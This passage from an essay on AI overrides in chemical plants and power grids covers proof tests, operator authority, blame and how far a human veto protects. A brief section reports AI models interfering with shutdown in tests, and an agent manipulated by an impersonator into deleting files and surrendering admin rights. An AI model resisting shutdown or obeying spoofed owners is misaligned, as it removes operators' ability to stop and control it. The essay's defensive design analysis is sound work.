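Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* explains why the crew could not correct the tail's position by hand. Doing so would have taken 40 turns of the wheel. In simulator trials, investigators found that the wheel became harder to turn as the aircraft flew faster and the tail moved further out of position. With the tail as far out as it was on flight 302, they could not move the wheel above 220 knots. The aircraft was flying much faster than that, partly because the engines were still at take-off power. The crew switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

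A technician testing the cutout on the ground would have seen it work, and in the air it did stop the automation. But it left two people with a job they could not physically do, in conditions the automation had helped create.

The equivalent test for an AI override starts from a bad state. At Yokkaichi, where operators would have to set two valves by hand, switching the AI off on a dry afternoon with the column running smoothly would be a useful first test. But an operator who needs to override the AI may have to take over during heavy rain, after the AI has been mishandling the column for an hour.

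### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then failed to close. An indicator in the control room led the operators to believe it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours, and part of the reactor's core melted.

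The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the indicator light showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The plant had installed the light because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier, so the people who chose this remedy knew which fault they needed to detect, but the light could not reveal it.

An "AI off" message can have the same defect. It may mean that the control system sent a command to stop, that the AI's server acknowledged the command, or that the AI can no longer move the valve. The operator needs to know the last of these, which is the hardest to measure.

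### A test programme for an AI override

When a plant relies on an operator's response to an alarm to prevent a major accident, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* counts the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator uses as parts of one safety function. An override of an AI has the same parts, so it makes sense to test them together. An owner who tests the software and the operator separately may never discover that the operator's command goes to the wrong controller.

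For a plant like the one at Yokkaichi, a basic programme could look like this:

| Test | When | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Press the override and follow the command to each valve | At fixed intervals and after every relevant change | The valves ignore further commands from the AI and move to, or stay in, the intended position |
| Try each backup stop with the others disabled | At fixed intervals | Each one works alone |
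| Cut the AI's power, network connection and data in turn | On installation and after changes to any of them | The valves behave as designed and the operators get an alarm |
| Override the AI in a simulator, starting from a serious fault | Regularly, for every operator | The operator regains control before any harm would occur |
| Run the real plant without the AI | Regularly, on different shifts | The shift reaches stable manual control within the time allowed |

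Owners can use the formula to set fixed test intervals for the equipment. An owner who wants an average failure probability of 0.01 from a mechanism with 0.02 dangerous failures a year has to test it yearly. To catch faults introduced by a software change, the owner has to test after the change. Relevant changes include new versions of the AI, updates to the control system, new firewall rules and changes to user accounts. An expired password can also disable an override, even if no one has touched the software.

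This could be a heavy burden if the vendor updates the AI every week. Engineers can run most of the checks automatically on a copy of the control system and test only the last few steps on the live system. An owner may also reasonably accept fewer updates in order to know that the stop works.

A poor testing method can hide a fault as effectively as not testing. Before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, technicians tested a critical high-level alarm every six months, usually by pushing its float up with a metal rod. The float had a defect that probably stopped it from rising properly in liquid, so the alarm sounded when technicians used the rod but not when the vessel was dangerously full. The manufacturer had recommended raising the liquid level instead, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. Testing an AI override while the AI is idle is a similar shortcut. During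 the test, the AI should be sending commands at its normal rate, with normal network traffic.

**Confirmation should come from the equipment.** A sensor on the valve can show its position, and a flow meter in the pipe can show whether moving the valve had the expected effect. Both readings should reach the operator without passing through the AI. Engineers can also check that the AI has lost control by sending a small, harmless command from its account after the override and making sure that nothing moves. This is better evidence than seeing the valve stay still for ten minutes after the override, because the AI might not have tried to move it.

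A drill without the AI tests the fallback. It should measure the time from when the operator presses the override until the process has settled within its limits and stayed there, perhaps for half an hour, under manual control or older automation. The owner can then compare that time with how long a fault would take to cause harm. If a column would flood 20 minutes after a certain fault and the night shift needs 35 minutes to steady it, the veto exists in name only for that fault, even if the operator presses the button immediately.

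The drill is worth little unless it takes place under ordinary conditions, with the usual number of staff and no vendor engineers present. Some of the staff should be people who have never run the plant without the AI. The drill should also remove everything the AI provides. If the AI normally sorts the alarms or predicts the next hour's feed, operators who keep those screens during the drill are still getting its help. Some drills should last past a shift change, because the incoming shift also has to understand a plant that the AI is no longer running. Regular drills also counter the loss of skill described earlier.

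The drill should also cover switching the AI back on. Before the AI takes control again, it can run in an advisory role for a while so that operators can compare its proposed settings with their own. They can also check that no old instructions are still queued.

### The cost and risk of live tests

Owners have good reasons to avoid some tests. HSE notes that testing would destroy certain devices, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder. Other tests would expose workers to dangerous pressures or chemicals, and some are impossible while the plant is running. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board accepts that repeatedly testing the blowout preventer's high-pressure closing could cause excessive wear.

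Testing also gives people a chance to make mistakes. Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests* describes a procedure that includes getting permits, warning everyone affected, taking the safety system out of service, testing it and returning it to service. Someone can forget the last step. At Three Mile Island, operators discovered eight minutes into the accident that valves on the emergency feedwater lines were closed. One likely explanation was that nobody had reopened them after a test two days earlier.

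More frequent testing can therefore make protection worse. Suppose that engineers have to disconnect an override for eight hours to test it, and that the AI keeps running meanwhile. The override is then unavailable for two reasons, hidden faults and testing:

average unavailability = (failure rate × test interval ÷ 2) + (time disconnected ÷ test interval)

With 0.02 failures a year, the total is lowest, at about 0.006, when engineers test the override every three and a half months. Testing it every month raises the total to nearly 0.012, slightly higher than with yearly testing. Engineers can easily avoid this problem by switching the AI off whenever the override is out of service, so that there is nothing to veto.

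Turning off an AI is usually cheaper than testing an emergency shutdown, because the plant can keep producing. At a site with good older automation, such as one of Google's data centres, turning the AI off one day a month gives up about a thirtieth of the energy the AI saves. At Yokkaichi, which has no such automation to fall back on, a drill costs more, but one that lasts a single shift is still a small expense for a chemical plant.

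A better objection is that the drill could cause an upset. An owner can reduce that risk by starting in a simulator, choosing a quiet period, bringing in extra staff the first time and agreeing in advance when to abandon the attempt. If the owner still considers it too dangerous to run the plant without the AI for one well-prepared morning, it is hard to believe that the operators could manage without it at three in the morning with no warning. An emergency does justify risks that a drill does not, but without the drill the fallback remains untested, and the owner should not describe it as a reliable safeguard.

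Owners have an obvious reason to skip live tests, which cost money now and usually reveal no faults. Regulation may not correct this. Montana's legislators, for example, dropped a testing requirement from their bill on AI in critical infrastructure.

### A stop that the AI cannot alter

In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Perez treats this as a reason why stopping AI agents differs from stopping an escalator or a chemical plant, because a sufficiently capable system may circumvent the stop, and its activity may continue elsewhere after it is halted in one place.

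An override that doesn't rely on the AI's software protects against ordinary faults as well as against an AI that resists being turned off, though nothing suggests that the controller of a distillation column would resist. If the override works by sending the AI a request to stop, it depends on the AI's own software, so it is reliable mainly when the AI is working properly, which is when operators need it least. A crash, a corrupted update or an attacker could disable the AI's good behaviour and the override together, as the flood at Fukushima disabled both the cooling and the lamps.

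If an override relies on the AI complying with a request to stop, a successful test is evidence about the version tested, in the situation it was in. A later version, or the same version in a different situation, may not comply. If a switch blocks the AI's commands before they reach the valve, the result does not depend on what the AI computes.

At a plant, the switch could be a key on the local controller that makes the controller reject every command from the AI and hand control of the valve to the fallback. The AI should have no account that can change the controller's program, the network rules, the alarm limits or the record of who pressed what. It also should not write or update the override software, or produce the display that confirms the result. If an AI agent works through several systems, operators need a way to block it at each one. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the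 ability to stop an agent at every site where someone can halt it.

An extra, independent switch is another idle device that can develop hidden faults, so it needs its own proof tests. It must also lead to a safe state. Cutting power to a valve, rather than just the AI's access to it, might slam the valve shut.

Engineers should test whether the override is separate from the AI, as well as whether it stops the AI. They can use the AI's own credentials to try to disable the override, change its settings and switch the AI back on after an operator has stopped it. If any attempt succeeds, the AI or anyone who takes control of it could do the same, so the operator's veto depends on the system it is supposed to stop.

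## Who may use the override, and what happens to them if they do?

Even a switch that works needs someone willing to press it. In the fatal escalator accident of February 2026, described earlier, riders at Davis station near Boston went more than twenty minutes without pressing a marked stop button. More than a dozen commuters walked past the trapped man, Steven McCluskey, according to The Nightly's *Escalator accident*. Perez adds that the first call for help came after about twenty minutes, and that two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. At least two riders were therefore willing to help but did not use the button.

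On 31 July, after the transit authority's publicity campaign, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and she injured her hand. A rider stopped the escalator in only about two minutes.

The two accidents are weak evidence that the campaign worked, because they differed in other ways. The rider who pressed the button in July was just ahead of the woman on the escalator, according to the Boston television station WHDH (2026), whereas the people passing in February were on a parallel staircase. News coverage of McCluskey's death may also have taught riders about the button. And even if the campaign had no effect and riders press the button in half of all such accidents, one failure followed by one success would happen a quarter of the time.

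The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) reports a third case, in June, when passers-by stopped an escalator that had trapped someone's loose clothing and the person escaped unhurt. On the same assumption, one failure followed by two successes would happen an eighth of the time. That is still weak evidence that riders' behaviour changed, and it doesn't show whether the campaign or the news caused any change.

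Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority once kept quiet about the emergency stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make people fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. One British train company counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018. Pranks are less of a worry in a control room, but an owner who makes an AI override easier to use should still expect more needless stops.

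### Pilots who land anyway

Most airlines have a written rule that pilots must break off an unstable landing approach, climb away and try again (a go-around). Pilots follow this rule only about 3 per cent of the time. An approach is unstable if, below a certain height, the aircraft is outside one or more limits on things such as speed, rate of descent and flight path.

Blajev and Curtis (2017) put unstable approaches at 3.5 to 4 per cent of all approaches in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report to the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation. So about 400 in 10,000 approaches are unstable, and perhaps 12 of those 400 end in the go-around that the rules require.

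Fear of punishment doesn't explain this. The project surveyed 2,340 pilots and divided them into four groups by what they had done in recent unstable approaches. In each group, only 3 to 7 per cent said their company reprimanded pilots for going around, while 43 to 50 per cent said it reprimanded them for landing from an unstable approach. Even the pilots who had landed anyway mostly expected their company to support a go-around.

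The larger difference was in how dangerous the approach had seemed. Some pilots had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the previous five years, and the researchers chose at random which event each of them would describe. Those who described a go-around rated the risk of the instability at 4.2 out of 6 on average, compared with 2.4 for those who described a landing. The random choice rules out differences between the pilots as the explanation, but the go-arounds involved more wind shear and poorer visibility, so those approaches may really have been more dangerous. Pilots may also remember an approach as riskier because they broke it off.

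The other person in the cockpit seems to influence the decision to go around too. Among pilots describing a go-around, 56 per cent recalled somebody prompting the crew to make one, compared with 13 per cent of those describing a landing. Pilots who landed also reported slightly more pressure from their peers, but not from their company.

Many pilots considered the limits unrealistic, and most of the landings they described were fairly normal, so they had little reason to change their minds. Yet on average they leaned towards agreeing that they should not have continued.

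Managers did little about it. Blajev and Curtis describe them as generally disengaged and poorly aware of the risk. But a couple of airlines said their crews followed the rule nearly every time, so low compliance is not inevitable.

More go-arounds would not always be better. Crews reported that one in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Blajev and Curtis therefore recommend approach limits that pilots find sensible, automatic alerts when an approach breaks them, and a follow-up without punishment whenever a crew lands from an unstable approach.

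The last of these would be easy to copy in a control room. Owners tend to investigate when an operator stops an AI, because production has suffered. If they don't also ask questions when an operator sees a warning and lets the AI continue, only operators who override it have to explain themselves to a manager. Owners should review both kinds of decision.

### Missing authority and missing switches

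The button at Davis station worked, and anyone could press it. In many other cases of harm, the people who might have stopped a system lacked either the authority or the means. Perez's study of AI incidents tries to make a rough count of such cases, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents that Perez analysed. A company that withdrew its product after the harm was complete did not count as having stopped it. In 340 of the 972, somebody could have stopped the system with an existing switch or legal power but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but something needed for it was missing:

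| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

Legal authority was therefore the missing element in 83 per cent of the informational cases but only 20 per cent of the physical ones.

The two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified every incident independently, and Perez settled the hardest disagreements. The models agreed about 80 per cent of the time on what had stopped the system, but only about 60 per cent of the time on whether a stop had been feasible. Their agreement on feasibility scored 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed five. There is no agreement figure for the choice between legal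 and technical causes, which the table depends on.

One coding rule also pushed the informational cases towards "legal" by requiring the models to classify deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap. Perez acknowledges, however, that reliably screening such content is not technically feasible either. The contrast between informational and physical harm is large enough that it is probably real, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

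The physical cases also don't closely resemble a power grid or a chemical plant. Of the 51 cases with no technical means of stopping the system, 18 involved chatbots, mostly in connection with self-harm or bad medical advice, and 15 involved vehicles. A plant owner normally has the legal right to switch off equipment on its own site, so the harder legal question there is which employee may use that right.

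### Authority in refineries and on the grid

US workplace safety rules assign the emergency shutdown of a hazardous chemical process to "qualified operators". Other employees may refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. Refusing protects those employees but does not shut down the process.

California's refinery rule, in force since October 2017, fills part of that gap by letting any employee recommend a shutdown and the unit's qualified operator order one. This division makes sense for a process that is dangerous to stop in the wrong order. A contractor who smells gas may know something that operators in the control room don't, but the qualified operator knows which pump to stop first. The rule covers only petroleum refineries, so it does not help workers at chemical plants.

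People who can only recommend a stop also need a reply when they do. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage on a London Underground train at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told them that. An employee who reports a strange valve movement and hears nothing back may try something just as dangerous, or may not report the next problem.

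Electricity grid operators have a duty to act as well as the authority to do so. Under TOP-001, a mandatory standard of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, each company that operates a transmission system must act to keep its area reliable, by itself or by instructing others. Power stations and local distributors must obey its instructions unless they physically can't or doing so would break safety, equipment or legal requirements. Another standard, EOP-011, requires emergency plans to include load shedding that operators control by hand and can carry out quickly enough for the emergency.

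These standards place the duty on the company, so the company still has to make clear that the person on shift may cut power to a city without calling an executive first. Having the authority or duty to act does not guarantee that someone will. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to shed load in 2003 and did not use it, and pilots do not always go around when they are required to.

The standards were also written with power companies in mind. They do not require software vendors to obey a grid operator's instructions, so a company that buys an AI controller has to use the contract and the design to make sure it can stop the AI.

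### Rules for an AI override

Every shift should have a named person who holds the override, with a deputy for breaks. Authority that belongs to everybody may go unused, as it did in February at Davis station. Others can still ask for a stop, and the rules should specify how they can reach the holder and how soon they will get an answer.

The system must also verify who is giving the order. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. A password would prevent that but could lock out a flustered operator in an emergency. A physical switch in a room that only the operators on shift can enter avoids both problems.

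The holder needs written triggers for using the override. For a distillation column, these might include a valve position outside an agreed range, two sensors that disagree, or data more than a minute old. Some triggers should cover gradual change, because an AI can drift a long way through steps that each look reasonable. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, which Perez examined, set a firm trigger. A driver who ran over an explosive warning charge on the track had to stop, and if no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal. FirstEnergy's operators, by contrast, took their alarms' silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

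The list is meant to relieve operators of the decision in clear cases. No list will cover every fault, so they should also be free to override on suspicion. Operators should help set the limits, because they will probably ignore any they think are unrealistic, as pilots do.

**Operators should not need the vendor's consent to override the AI.** They may want the vendor's advice, but an operator on a night shift cannot wait for a support line in another time zone to open. The owner should check that using the override doesn't breach the contract or void a performance guarantee, and that it works without a login to the vendor's servers.

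Somebody outside the plant can also stop the AI. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. A plant that relied on Fable 5 would have needed its fallback for nearly three weeks, even though no operator had chosen to switch to it.

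Operators also need protection when they stop an AI for good reasons and turn out to be wrong. The arithmetic shows how often this should happen. If a stop would prevent the accident, it is worth making when:

probability of an accident > cost of stopping ÷ cost of the accident

Suppose stopping the AI costs $20,000 in lost production and an accident would cost $10 million. The operator should stop the AI whenever the chance of an accident exceeds one in 500. Near that threshold, 499 out of 500 correct decisions to stop will look like mistakes afterwards. An owner who reprimands operators for stops that turn out to be unnecessary would be punishing them for almost all of these correct decisions. If stopping is itself dangerous, that risk adds to the cost of stopping and raises the threshold.

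The fair standard is whether the stop was reasonable given what the operator knew at the time. Under London's transport byelaws, people can be punished for using an emergency alarm only if they do so "without reasonable cause". Operators will not believe a handbook's promise to apply this standard if the last person to stop the AI lost a bonus. Owners could record the cost of overrides separately from a shift's production figures, and publicly thank operators for reasonable stops that proved unnecessary.

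Somebody must also decide when the AI may return to service. Aviation has a good model. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence, before anyone had established the cause of the second crash, and set no date for its return. It lifted the ban in November 2020, but each aircraft still needed specified corrections before it could fly again.

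An AI override can follow the same pattern, so that weak evidence is enough to stop the system but restarting it takes stronger evidence. The owner should decide in advance who examines the fault, what would count as a repair and who approves the restart. The person approving it should not be the manager who is behind on a production target. But restarting after a false alarm should be quick, because operators would avoid using the override if it always led to a month of meetings.

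### The moral crumple zone

When an accident does happen, the operator may take the blame for it, even if they barely controlled the system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

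Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the idea to a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona. A self-driving Uber test car failed to classify a pedestrian correctly and killed her. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over in such a case, had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

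Htin sees the driver's distraction as a predictable result of watching a system that usually works. That is fair, but the driver was still partly to blame, because watching the road was possible and was the whole job. The company was also responsible, because it designed a job that people are known to do badly. A prosecution that concentrates on the driver leaves the job unchanged for the next driver.

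Operators may face blame whatever they do. Htin gives the example of social workers who use predictive algorithms. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the system and a tragedy follows, but also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates. A grid operator could be in the same position, though the two risks are not quite equal. An override can be traced to one person, whereas a decision to let the AI continue may leave no trace and can look like a software failure. An operator worried about blame will therefore often find it safer to do nothing.

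Negligence law could shift some of this responsibility to the companies. American courts often decide whether somebody was negligent with the Learned Hand formula, under which a person or company is at fault for skipping a precaution if:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. For example, a drill that reduced the yearly chance of a $10 million accident by one percentage point would save $100,000 a year on average. An owner who skipped it to save $30,000 would be negligent.

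The formula is harder to apply to the operator. Htin argues that if a company uses an AI because it detects patterns that people cannot, the burden of checking its output "effectively approaches infinity". Courts may then rely on hindsight and assume that somebody was careless because an accident happened. "Infinity" overstates the burden at most plants, where operators can see that a tank is overfilling without knowing why the AI opened the valve. But if an AI's errors show up only after the damage is done, Htin is right that nobody can fulfil a duty to check its output.

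Htin proposes three duties instead:

- The company that uses the AI must design the operator's job around human abilities and train people for the AI's failures as well as its normal operation.
- The developer must show that the AI is robust. If it causes harm that nobody can explain, a court would presume negligence unless the developer had followed a recognised standard for managing risk.
- Both must monitor the AI in use and fix known faults, and the company using it must report major failures or even near misses to a central database.

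The first duty would help operators most, because a court would ask whether the owner had made oversight possible before asking why the operator failed. The second is weaker than it looks, because a developer could escape the presumption by producing the right documents, even if no operator had ever managed to stop its AI in a realistic test. A better defence would require results from such tests.

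A shared database of near misses would let owners learn from one another's overrides, which they now rarely publish. But operators could become more reluctant to override the AI if a report might be used in a lawsuit or a disciplinary hearing. The database therefore needs to record what the AI did and what the operator could see, without the operator's name.

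## What does rare use show, and how much protection does a veto add?

If owners did share records of their overrides, most would probably report very few. A low override rate could mean that the AI is rarely wrong or that operators rarely notice when it is, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

### Explanations for a single override

An AI's decision can be sound or wrong, and an operator can override it or let it through. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sorts airport screeners' decisions about bags into the same four outcomes. Overrides come from two of them, because an operator may catch an error or may cancel a sound decision by mistake:

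override rate = AI error rate × share of errors caught + share of sound decisions × false override rate

Suppose operators override one of an AI's 1,000 decisions. If they never cancel sound decisions, the AI may have made one error, which they caught, or ten errors, of which they missed nine. If they do sometimes cancel sound decisions, they may have caught nothing at all. Each row of this table gives an override rate of one in 1,000:

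| Errors by the AI | Errors caught | Errors missed | Sound decisions cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Trends in the override rate are just as ambiguous. If the rate halves over a year, the AI may have improved, or the operators may be catching half as many of its errors.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, recommends comparing the override rate with the AI's measured error rate. It argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing". That is too harsh when errors are rare, because even an excellent operator may have had nothing to catch. If an AI averages one error in 10,000 decisions, there is a 61 per cent chance that it makes none in 5,000. But after 50,000 decisions without an override, the operator has probably missed about five errors.

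To make this comparison, the owner has to measure the AI's error rate without relying on the operators. Engineers can examine a random sample of past decisions, including ones nobody questioned, without knowing which the operators overrode.

Such an audit has to be large if errors are rare. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on whether AI saves time, works out when a reviewer could sensibly stop checking an AI's work. With all costs in minutes, this is when the AI's error rate falls below:

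average time to find an error ÷ (cost of missing it − cost of repairing it)

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and missing it adds 600 minutes of work. The threshold error rate is then about 0.85 per cent, and an owner needs 352 error-free checks to be 95 per cent confident that the AI is below it. An error at a chemical plant could create far more work. If missing one added 600,000 minutes (10,000 hours), the threshold would be one error in about 120,000 decisions, and the owner would need about 360,000 error-free checks. Very few owners could justify telling operators to stop watching on that basis.

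Operators also can't catch errors in decisions they never look at. AI companies have published extreme figures on how they monitor their own agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and that people read about 50 of them. It estimates that people review at most about 0.0001 per cent of agent activity. If those reviewers rarely objected, that would mostly reflect how little they read.

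### Seeded faults

An owner can use seeded faults, the harmless planted errors described earlier, to measure what share of errors operators catch, because it knows how many it planted.

The share of seeded faults that operators catch helps the owner interpret the override rate. Suppose operators overrode an AI 100 times last year, and a review finds that 60 of those overrides were justified. If operators catch 60 per cent of seeded faults, the AI probably made about 100 errors, and 40 of them got through. If they catch only 10 per cent, it probably made about 600 errors, and 540 got through. This calculation assumes that the AI's own errors are as easy to spot as the seeded ones, which may not be true.

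Operators can also catch every fault in a few trials and still have a substantial miss rate. If they miss a share m of faults, the chance that they catch all k faults is (1 − m)^k. With a miss rate of 10 per cent and 30 faults, that chance is 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. So an owner whose operators catch 30 out of 30 can be 95 per cent confident only that the miss rate is no more than about 10 per cent. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

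Showing that the miss rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without a miss, or about 475 with one miss. An operator who faced one seeded fault a week would need almost six years to reach 300, and by then the owner would probably have replaced the AI. The owner can pool results from several operators, but a good average may hide one person who misses far more than the rest. Most owners can realistically hope to show a miss rate below 10 per cent, but not below 1 per cent.

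### Projected threats at airports

Many airports already test their screeners with seeded faults. A system called threat image projection adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's belongings, and the screener has to spot it. Screeners then learn how they did, which they rarely can from normal work because real threats are so uncommon. In the United States, screeners who spot less than a target share of the images in a month must take extra training, according to *Aviation Security*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

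Airport baggage screeners usually spot most projected threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport spotted 88 per cent, and cite earlier studies with rates of about 80 and 90 per cent.

They then had 51 screeners rate a sample of 600 such images. The screeners considered about a third unrealistic, either because the threat looked out of place or because no terrorist would have put it there. For example, some images had a gun lying on top of a small purse. The screeners considered 65 per cent of images unrealistic when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent when it was in a bag.

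Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the results probably overstate how many real threats screeners would spot. They still consider the system useful for comparing screeners, because those who spot more projected threats also do better in a separate certification test.

The 88 per cent also comes from people who regularly see projected threats. The experiments on rare targets found that people miss more of them when they are rare, and one purpose of the system is to make threats less rare. An owner that tested its operators for a month and then stopped couldn't assume that they would keep catching as many errors.

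People may also behave differently when they expect a test. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, tested screeners by having local staff arrange for people to carry forbidden items through checkpoints. In 2015 it hired a contractor to run the same tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than in the local tests. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. At one small airport, staff had trouble finding anyone the screeners wouldn't recognise. The scores are classified, so the size of the difference is unknown, but GAO reports that it shrank after TSA discussed the results with the airports.

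Secrecy would be even harder in a control room with a dozen operators. If tests always came in the first week of the month, operators might watch closely that week and relax afterwards. They might also learn to recognize fake orders, or assume that a real error was a test and wait for somebody to say so. An owner can reduce these problems by choosing test times at random, using outside testers and copying faults from the AI's past errors.

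What operators hear about the AI's reliability may also affect how well they catch its errors. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI model checked short financial briefs written by another AI. When Lijo told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. This is weak evidence about people, but it fits the finding that people miss targets more often when the targets are rare. An owner who tells operators that the AI is almost never wrong may make its errors harder to catch.

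Testing can also lapse. Nearly 14 per cent of US airports reported no results from threat image projection in the 2013 financial year. TSA said the gaps in its data arose partly because airports had switched the system off for long periods when new X-ray machines were incompatible with the software. GAO later noted that TSA had issued new procedures in October 2016 for running the tests and collecting results.

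Seeding faults in a live control room is riskier than adding a gun to an X-ray image, because an operator might respond to a fake order by shutting down a real plant. The software should therefore reveal the test as soon as the operator responds, before any command reaches the equipment. A simulator avoids this danger, but operators in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong.

### Multiplying along the chain

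Noticing an error is only the first link in the chain set out earlier. An owner can estimate the protection from the whole veto by multiplying four probabilities:

chance of stopping a dangerous action = chance of noticing it × chance of deciding to act, having noticed × chance of acting in time, having decided × chance that the mechanism works when used

Nobody has published these values for an AI in critical infrastructure, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose operators notice 70 per cent of the AI's dangerous actions, decide to stop 80 per cent of the ones they notice, and act in time on 90 per cent of those, and the veto mechanism works 99 per cent of the time. The veto then stops 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.50, or about half, of the dangerous actions, which is well below even the lowest of the four rates, 70 per cent.

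The owner could try to improve any of the four:

| Improvement | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The mechanism never fails | 50% |
| Operators who decide to act always do so in time | 55% |
| Operators act on 95% of the dangers they notice | 59% |
| Operators notice 95% of dangerous actions | 68% |

A better button adds little protection, because only one override in a hundred was failing because of the button. Owners may be tempted to start there anyway, since buying a button is easier than changing how people watch a screen. The priority would change if nobody had tested the button and it worked only half the time, because repairing it would then double the protection.

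The calculation leaves out the chance that the fallback fails. If operators or older automation keep the plant safe in nine of ten cases after a successful override, the overall figure drops from 50 to 45 per cent.

Each probability must also assume that the previous step went as it would in a real emergency. Suppose 90 per cent of operators respond in time in drills where a supervisor announces the fault at once. If operators working alone usually take five minutes to notice the same fault, they have less time left to respond, and fewer will meet the deadline. Multiplying by the drill's 90 per cent would overstate the protection.

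A veto that stops half of all dangerous actions halves the resulting accidents. For the same veto to cut them by a factor of ten, operators would have to succeed at each of the three human steps about 97 per cent of the time.

### What process safety allows for an operator

Engineers in the chemical industry have long had to estimate how reliably operators respond, and they usually assume that an operator reduces the frequency of an accident by a factor of ten. In layer of protection analysis, they estimate how often something goes wrong and multiply by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. Suppose a faulty controller would overfill a tank once in ten years. The operator fails to respond properly to the high-level alarm one time in ten, and the safety instrumented system fails one time in a hundred. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in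 10,000 years.

HSE gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator fails to act correctly in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, it might be as low as 0.01. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), a conference presentation, describes some companies that count no risk reduction from alarms and others that count a reduction by a factor of up to 100.

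IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, limits how much risk reduction a plant's owner can claim for its operators. Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) explains that a plant's basic control system, including the operator's actions, can count as a layer of protection that reduces risk by a factor of less than 10. An owner can claim a factor above 10 for an alarm and the operator who answers it, but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) then classifies them together as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet the standard's stricter requirements. HSE advises keeping such alarms separate from the process control system and giving operators a simple written response that never varies.

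Even the ordinary credit of 0.1 has conditions. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) sets out a method for deciding when an operator's response counts as an independent protection layer (IPL). The table compares the method's main conditions with the earlier example of an AI that reroutes power on a grid.

| Condition | The operator's veto on the grid |
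|---|---|
| No single failure can disable both this safeguard and another one | The AI may also supply the forecast that the operator uses to judge its orders |
| The operator has at least 15 minutes to detect, diagnose and act | The operator has two minutes |
| There are explicit criteria and instructions | No alarm marks the order as dangerous |
| One person can respond alone | The operator may have to phone a supervisor or a power station |
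| The operator can see that the response has worked | A message that the order is cancelled may not show what the substation did |
| Drills or other evidence support the claimed reliability, and the owner audits it | The owner would have to arrange this |

If a response fails any of the four conditions in the middle of the table, the owner has to justify the 0.1 with a calculation or with drills. Bridges and colleagues give no credit for diagnosing a novel fault, which is often what a veto over an AI is for. They cite data suggesting that operators in a nuclear control room have a 90 per cent chance of diagnosing a fault correctly if given 10 minutes, and 99 per cent if given 40.

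Their calculation starts from the lowest human error rate they consider possible, 0.0008, and multiplies it by factors for working conditions and practice. The practice factor, leaving out a term that matters only for people who practise very often, is:

(250 ÷ number of times the operator practises or performs the response each year)^0.6

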